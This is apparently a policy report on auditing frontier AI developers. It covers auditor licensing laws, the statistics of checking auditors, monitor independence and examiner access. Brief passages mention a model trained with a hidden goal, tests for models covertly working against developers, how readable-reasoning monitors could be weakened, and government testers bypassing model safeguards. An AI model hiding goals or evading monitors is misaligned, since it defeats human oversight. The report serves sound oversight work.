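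The designation has one legal attraction. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording covers whether the audit took place, not what it found. A court will presumably want to see the report, but a company might hope for some credit from a cheap audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect companies more than people. The agency could reduce that risk by recognizing only standards that require the auditor to examine the product as well as the paperwork.

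Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward their deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Registry of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | Not changed |

Registration will therefore be optional in practice for about 13 months after the registry opens. The criteria matter sooner, because Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028. The Illinois act does not set up a licensing system, but Illinois could accept auditors that California has designated instead of building its own system.

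### The federal license

Federal lawmakers have proposed going further. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have had CAISI certify the IVOs and required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The sponsors then split the package so that each part could go to the right committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act.

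The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23, moves the licensing of auditors from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. An applicant submits a plan that covers its tests and metrics, how it will follow up on faults, how it will keep pace with new technology, and who will do the work. The under secretary may license the applicant only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

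Requiring independence from the whole industry is much stricter than California's test, which covers only the company being assessed. Read literally, the requirement might exclude evaluators whose main income comes from testing models for developers, and nearly all experienced evaluators have worked with developers in some way. The regulations would have to define independence. A workable definition might cap the share of income an IVO gets from any AI company outside its required assessments.

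The license would cover only the IVOs that review the largest developers. The yearly compliance audits apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Their auditors must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, but they need no license. Unvetted auditors would therefore check the medium-sized developers, which may have the least experience with safety work.

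IVOs would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. That closes a loophole in the Illinois law, under which the developer gets the report first. The IVO's lead partner would sign to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill also bans material misrepresentations, but the fines of up to $1 million a day described in the sponsors' summary are for developers. An IVO would mainly risk losing its license.

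Unlike California's laws, the bill ties the license to whether the IVO's verdicts were right. The under secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified fail to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO keeps its license if it shows that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out. An auditor that hides a fault to keep a client would therefore risk its whole business. An IVO may protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, though the requirement to recommend adequate remedies should discourage that.

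It is hard to prove that a model fell below the acceptable level, which the bill defines as the level at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring $50 billion in benefits a year, and the model has a 4% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion a year, so the model would pass. Two honest IVOs could also reach opposite verdicts because they trusted different forecasts of the benefits. An official trying to revoke a license would have to win a dispute over these estimates against the IVO and probably the developer too. Regulations that set maximum acceptable probabilities for particular disasters would give both the IVO and the official a clearer standard.

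The bill also includes little detail about the office that would do all this. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who would be responsible for the licensing rules, the minimum standards for frameworks, the thresholds and the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists these duties. Several of the rules would be due within 180 days of enactment.

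House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers in January, so a reintroduced bill is likely to look more like Trahan's version than the July version.

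### Competition among auditors

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect competition to improve auditors' methods, as Hadfield and Clark do in their proposal for regulatory markets. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, and that a verifier whose work proves unreliable can lose its license. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing verifiers to writing technical standards into law.

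Fixed rules for audits have limits. The PIP implants passed under a procedure that everyone followed, and a test of AI models can become outdated within months. But competing auditors improve what their customers notice, and a developer sees the price, speed and verdict more easily than the accuracy. European notified bodies have competed for decades because a manufacturer can go to one in any member state. In 2012, reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an artificial hip with a dangerous design and found a notified body in Slovakia willing to approve it.

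A common standard would limit how far auditors could compete by being lenient. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board, like those in accounting and aviation, that would keep revising the rules for audits. They think that standards written by the industry lack credibility and that fixed regulations soon become obstacles. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar concern in opposing AB 1405. Its witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal, a service that reports on public hearings. Her concern is a good reason to write the standards quickly, but a weaker reason to leave auditors unregistered until they are written.

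Standards and licenses can also favor established companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology and co-authors call this danger "regulatory moats". A small group with a better way to detect deception may not be able to afford the paperwork for a full license. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by letting an IVO subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for it.

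Competition among auditors would work better if the regulator measured their accuracy and published the results. Developers, legislators and insurers could then see which auditors find real faults, and an auditor with a better method could prove it. This would be difficult for frontier AI because there are very few audits to measure.

### Ten audits a year

Suppose officials repeat every frontier audit in a year, ten in all, and find no false passes. If the true rate of false passes is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is:

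(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If checks of ten audits find no false passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the auditor's false-pass rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. Even with a perfect record on those checks, about one in four of the auditor's audits could still be a false pass.

| Audits repeated, no false pass found | Highest false-pass rate still plausible |
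|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Illinois, with about six audits a year, would need roughly ten years to show that the rate is below 5%. By then the models and the auditors' methods would have changed so much that the early audits would be weak evidence of the current rate.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the repeat audit always catches a false pass. If it catches only half of them, ten clean results are compatible with a true rate of 52%. The formula also assumes that the audits are independent, but three firms might do all ten, and a firm that misses a problem at one developer will probably miss it at the next. The back-checks in Gujarat worked partly because there were hundreds of plants and several readings at each.

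A regulator can get around the small number of frontier developers by testing auditors on planted faults. It could give them records with a missing safety test, a falsified log or an unapproved change to a safeguard, and count how many of the faults they find. If an auditor finds all of 20 planted faults, then by the same arithmetic the regulator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of faults of that kind. The test takes days instead of years, and the regulator can give the same one to every license applicant.

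In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all discovered the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. An accreditor could keep a collection of such models, replace them as they become known, and require every IVO to examine a few each year.

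Planted faults test an auditor's skill better than they test its honesty. An auditor who knows that a fault was planted has no client to protect and every reason to report it. A test of honesty works only if the auditor believes the case is real, as the officials who approved the gasoline-powered alarm clock did. When there are only six developers, all well known, officials cannot invent a fake one. They could instead arrange for a real developer to leave a harmless false record in its files, with only one or two people there aware of it. The developer might tip off the auditor, so this test should supplement repeat audits, not replace them.

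Incidents provide the other evidence about an auditor's work. After each critical safety incident, someone independent of both the developer and its auditor should read the last audit and establish whether the auditor examined the control that failed, what evidence the auditor had, and what it reported. The reviewer should judge the quality of the audit rather than the outcome, since an incident may occur even after a properly done audit. AB 1405's ten-year retention rule would make such reviews possible in California for covered audits.

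The reviews would be more useful if they included near misses. The FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly than New York does, because it includes any theft of a model's weights. Its definition would give reviewers more cases to learn from and help them identify, before anyone is hurt, which auditors had missed something.

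## Keeping government monitors independent and competent

Repeat audits and planted faults keep private auditors honest only if the officials who run them are independent and competent. Companies don't hire government monitors, which removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the factory audits in Gujarat, but monitors fail in other ways. They may rely on the industry for their knowledge, sympathize with the companies they watch, or hope to work for them. Politicians may decide what monitors look for and publish. Officials may also falsify data that the rest of the government depends on.

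### Boeing's own staff as certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners but does not employ enough engineers to check every part of one. Since 2009 it has let Boeing choose some of its own employees to act on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays them, and they approve their colleagues' work.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that at least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.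 Crashes of the 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA now approves each new company representative individually, and the law forbids managers to interfere with the representatives' work. Boeing's employees still do much of the certifying, because the FAA could not easily have replaced them. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against the representatives, but that retaliation could still happen through their salaries and furlough rankings.

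An AI monitor would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which has decades of accident reports to learn from. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Kapoor gives the example of an agent booking a flight, where an examiner who checks only the booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Examiners without their own methods will tend to borrow the developer's and miss whatever the developer misses. If an agency is so short of staff that it must let developers' employees run some of its tests, it should at least receive the raw results directly and be able to veto those employees' dismissal or demotion.

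### Gifts, jobs and sympathy

Until 2010 one agency in the US Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In September 2008 the department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the staff in one royalty program had accepted gifts from oil companies. A second report, on an office in Louisiana, described an inspector who inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

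On April 20, 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated put more weight on the offshore drilling regulator's conflicting goals and lack of expertise than on compromised inspectors, and nobody has shown that a compromised inspector caused the disaster. The goals conflicted because strict safety rules could slow the drilling that brought in revenue. The Interior Department split the regulator into three agencies, for leasing, revenue and safety, and barred inspectors from examining a former employer for two years. Six years later, the GAO found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed old weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

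Governments have a similar conflict with AI because they use the models they would check. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, now sits on the White House's "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A buyer has some reason to want a safe product, but it also wants the product soon, and an unfavorable test result would embarrass the officials who chose the product. Testers should therefore not report to the officials who buy the models.

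An official's sympathy for a company is harder to prove than open corruption, because a lenient official and a strict one rarely examine the same company. American banking was an exception because a 1994 law led federal and state supervisors to take turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. A bank could not choose which supervisor came next, so a consistent difference between their ratings of it must come mostly from the supervisors.

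Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation between federal and state supervisors to compare their leniency, and found that federal supervisors were systematically tougher. In a 2013 draft covering examinations from 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors made 38%. After a first federal examination, about 7% more banks went down a grade than up. At the next examination, by state supervisors, about 5% more went up than down. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most discretion.

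A stricter rating isn't necessarily more accurate, but what later happened to the banks suggests that the state supervisors were too lenient. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was about 40% more likely to get into severe trouble later. The researchers acknowledge that the gaps were not random, so this correlation does not prove that leniency caused the trouble. The study also found that federal examinations did not reduce lending.

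Concern for the local economy explained more of the leniency than any other factor the study tested. State supervisors were most lenient where unemployment was high, which is where weak banks most needed attention. They were also more lenient where they lacked money and trained staff. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, or for the idea that supervisors were pleasing future employers.

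The same pressure exists in AI. Most frontier developers are based in California, whose budget depends heavily on taxes from well-paid technology workers and investors. Federal officials worry more about China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, has rejected a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on, KUNR reports. That may be a good policy argument, but an examiner who believes delay helps China has a reason to overlook a borderline result.

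The prospect of a later job does seem to affect how officials work in some professions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private practice had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show their skill. AI evaluators look more like the patent examiners, because they would probably go to the companies they had examined. People near the top of American policy are already moving to AI companies. A former policy adviser to the national cyber director, who helped to shape the administration's approach to AI, left the government in June 2026 and joined OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*. Nothing suggests that the adviser did OpenAI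 any favors.

### Political control of CAISI

A government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, whether or not it has just taken office. In February 2025, Britain's Labour ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its agenda. It is a more serious problem if politicians can alter test results, hide them or punish the people who produce them.

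The US center began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new mission that focused more on foreign models and on protecting American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. Congress had never formally authorized the center (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so Lutnick could do this without a vote.

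In 2026 the center lost two directors in about three months. Collin Burns left in April, within a week of starting, after the White House realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, the replacement, resigned in July, and the administration gave no reason. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since.

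The center lost influence as well. Under an executive order of June 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers choose whether to submit them for review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Officials also told the center to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House about these reports on June 26 in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), so the concern wasn't only partisan. The Associated Press found that the center had still not resumed publishing in early November.

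An episode the same month showed why publishing test results matters. On June 12 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to stop foreign nationals from using them, citing the risk of cyberattacks and use by foreign intelligence services, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models. Lutnick lifted the ban nearly three weeks later and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports. The models can find weaknesses in software, so the order may have been justified. But Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the administration, and without published test results, outsiders could not tell whether the security risk or the dispute had prompted the order.

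In the fall Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan for three of the center's senior officials to answer to the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By November the White House had asked staff to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press. Trump replaced Cairncross the same month. Cairncross had at times clashed with other officials and the technology industry over how to oversee leading models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

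Staff who report to the White House cannot easily publish a finding that a leading American model is dangerous, because the president wants American companies to lead the world. Some people argue that a center closer to the president would get more money and attention. It possibly would, and the center's $10 million budget suggests that it needs both.

### False readings in China

For years, city officials in China ran the air monitors that their superiors used to judge them. From the early 2010s, the central government replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors that sent their data directly to Beijing. Cities switched on different days, so researchers could measure the earlier dishonesty. Replacing the equipment doesn't change the air, so a sudden jump in a city's reported figures on the day it switched reflects a change in reporting.

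Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported concentrations of PM10, the particles small enough to inhale, just before and just after 654 such switches. Reported pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed at that level. If the automatic figures were right, the manual ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 0.26).

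The new equipment may have measured differently, which could explain part of the jump. But Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities and cities with dirtier air had hidden more pollution. Officials under pressure to meet targets would produce that pattern, and differences between instruments don't obviously explain it. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, so people had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old figures.

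Automatic air monitors shifted cheating from falsifying numbers at a desk to tampering with the machines. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors' inlets to filter the air before it was measured, and a court later sent them to prison. Tampering with a machine is much harder, though, and leaves more evidence.

A state agency could falsify data about AI for similar reasons. A regional office might approve weak filings to attract companies, or a ministry might report that a model it had already bought had no problems. Automatic feeds would help with data that a machine can record, such as the computing power a cloud company supplies or the digital fingerprint of the weights on a server, but they can't show whether a model is dangerous.

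### Protecting the monitor

Congress could start by establishing the center in law, so that no cabinet secretary could rename or close it alone. Giving the director a fixed term longer than a president's would also help, but less than one might expect. FBI directors have ten-year terms, yet Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, and Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025 after Trump had named a successor. The Supreme Court also held in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, from dismissal by the president.

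The best evidence on legal independence comes from central banks. In a 1992 study of 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones, where the turnover rate of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. By that measure, two directors in three months is a bad sign for independence, whatever a future statute provides.

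A legal duty to publish helps only if someone can enforce it. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must by law publish its annual reports online. By August 2026 it had put all of them, including old ones, behind a login that needs a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office had already lost 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. An official justified the restriction by saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses.

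The concern is reasonable and applies to AI models too, but a monitor can withhold its methods and still publish which model it tested, for which risks, when, and with what result. The law could require the monitor to send its full report to congressional committees and the GAO on the same day it sends it to the commerce secretary, so that no single official could suppress it.

A government monitor's files will attract thieves. In 2015 the federal government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2017 a group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers worldwide. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, has since lost nearly a third of its staff, according to a letter described in MeriTalk's *House Democrats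 Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. An AI monitor should therefore examine the most dangerous material, above all a model's weights, on the developer's systems and keep no copy.

That letter asked the GAO to examine the cuts, and legislators could order the same kind of audit of an AI monitor every year. Auditors of government are good at exposing problems but have little power to fix them. For example, the inspector general's report on gifts at the Minerals Management Service came out 19 months before the blowout. An annual audit should at least reveal any decline in the monitor early, especially if it covers how many models the monitor tested, how many vacancies it has, and how many reports officials held back or changed.

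Cooling-off periods stop officials from going straight to a company they have examined. Federal bank examiners who led the supervision of a bank must wait a year before working for it. Such rules make hiring harder, and the mixed evidence on future jobs suggests that their benefits are modest. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000, far below what the labs pay, so a ban on working for any developer would drive away many of the best candidates. A better rule would cover only the developers whose models the official had examined, and the government would pay the official's salary during the wait. If 20 people left each year, those salaries would cost about $4 million. The rule on past jobs should be lighter than the one that apparently ended Burns's directorship. If AI examiners followed the two-year rule for offshore inspectors, a former Anthropic engineer could still examine the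 other five developers.

A second monitor provides a check when the first weakens, as long as both look at the same thing. Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors both oversaw the banks in every period. After they started taking turns, the banks' ratings improved and they reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the scheme, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that alternating was more lenient. Two AI monitors, such as the federal center and its British counterpart, should therefore test the same model at the same time and reach separate verdicts. Developers should not be able to choose between them, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it changed its federal supervisor after its existing ones had become stricter.

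NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body could pay salaries closer to the industry's and would be harder for a president to redirect. But it would get its money and most of its staff from the companies it monitored, so it would be a poor substitute for a government monitor and more useful as a supplement.

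## Giving examiners access and deciding how often they look

Even an independent and competent examiner will reach the wrong conclusion if they examine the wrong model, or if they examine the right one while the company is behaving unusually well. Frontier developers mostly control which model is examined and how the company behaves during the examination, because they decide what outsiders may see and usually know when examiners are coming.

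### What each level of access shows

| What the examiner gets | What they can establish | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That the model is dangerous, if it does something dangerous in front of them | What it could do with its safeguards off, and anything about unreleased models |
| Unrestricted queries, with safeguards off and no usage limits | What the model does when asked directly | Whether it is holding back, and how the company uses it |
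| Model internals, meaning the weights and the activity inside the model | Whether inspection or extra training brings out hidden abilities or goals | Whether the company runs this version, and whether staff follow the rules |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company did what it says, and how it uses models internally | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

An examiner who can use only the public product can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A refusal may mean that the model lacks the ability, that a safeguard blocked the answer, or that the examiner worded the question badly. Querying the model without safeguards helps the examiner tell the first two apart. The results still depend on the model cooperating, which is why access to the internals mattered in the 2025 experiment on a model with a hidden goal.

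To find out whether a company skipped a safety test, an examiner needs its records and someone who will explain them, but not the model's weights. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. He says an auditor given only documents, even a million of them, gets no more done than one given nothing, because auditors "need access to people, primarily."

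### AI Assurance Levels

An audit report should state how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What the audit offers | Their view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions about particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and a baseline for frontier AI |
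| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, tested across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

TÜV Rheinland's visits to the breast implant factory would rank near the bottom of such a scale, because the auditor trusted the manufacturer's paperwork. Any feasible audit of a frontier developer also has to take some of the developer's information on trust. The two upper levels need new technology, such as AI tools that read material too sensitive to share and pass on only a summary. The auditor would then also have to trust whoever supplies the tool.

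Reaching AAL-4 may also require legal powers. A company that intends to deceive its auditor can refuse to let the auditor search for evidence. A private auditor can then only resign or report the refusal, but a state can obtain a warrant.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Outside evaluators had already gone beyond testing public products before any of them worked inside a lab full time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a public report after the companies approved which confidential facts it could include. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether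 or not anyone was releasing a product.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model's network) remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work with other companies, though it generally tries to share details when the stakes justify it. An information barrier also prevents METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects from seeing what the six learn.

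The architecture exclusion could matter for safety as well as for trade secrets. Monitors now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out. An architecture that moved this reasoning out of readable text would weaken that check, so an evaluator should know about it before the company trains a large model that way.

Six people are also very few for the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and that something will go unreviewed. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot, which seems right, but it still gives them much more access than any American official can currently demand.

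### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI first tried a smaller version, in which the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents from July 21 to August 11, 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the devices OpenAI issued them stayed in the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a summary was made public.

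ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations in November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developer, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

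Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that models' reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavorable.

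Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

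Restricting interviews does more damage than restricting documents. An assessor who can see only agreed material needs employees to tell them what else exists, and employees who are worried about management are the least likely to say so while management is listening. Apollo also can't publish anything it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which warns readers without giving them the facts.

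| Arrangement | The company's control over the published report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, narrow reviews such as one by the biosecurity group SecureBio | Must approve publication |
| Anthropic, middle tier of access | Can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, METR's embedded team | Can redact within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks a cut was justified |
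| OpenAI, summer pilot | Could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Can request redactions and delays, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions |

Both companies promise not to remove a finding because it is unfavorable. This promise is hard to enforce because embarrassing facts about a training run are usually also confidential. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that she expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." The evaluator's right to object in public is therefore valuable, and the summer pilot did not include it.

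### What METR found in November

The first big test of these publication rights was a separate METR project at Anthropic, which began before the embedded team arrived. The project used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing credits.

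METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

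According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that, from public models alone, one could argue that a single model had jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same, but that adding the unreleased models made this argument hard to maintain. An examiner who saw only released products would have missed part of the trend.

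Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment because a second expert can't repeat the analysis. A regulator with the unredacted version could ask another evaluator to repeat it without making the evidence public.

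METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

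The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of each statement would have passed it. METR could object because it had the private text and could see how much uncertainty the public version omitted. METR (2026) had also found in May that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR published its original and updated reviews side by side. The criticism evidently led to revisions, but a similar problem appeared within months, so a single review would not have been enough.

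### Government tests before release

The British and American institutes have tested models before release since 2024, under agreements with the developers. Their joint reports that year covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In most cases, the American institute got around the Claude safeguards it tested. It found that o1 solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The institutes warned in both reports that their testers had limited time and resources.

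In 2025, OpenAI gave the two institutes and several private groups early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and final candidates of its o3 model, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). Early access lets testers find problems while the developer can still easily fix them. Later that year CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

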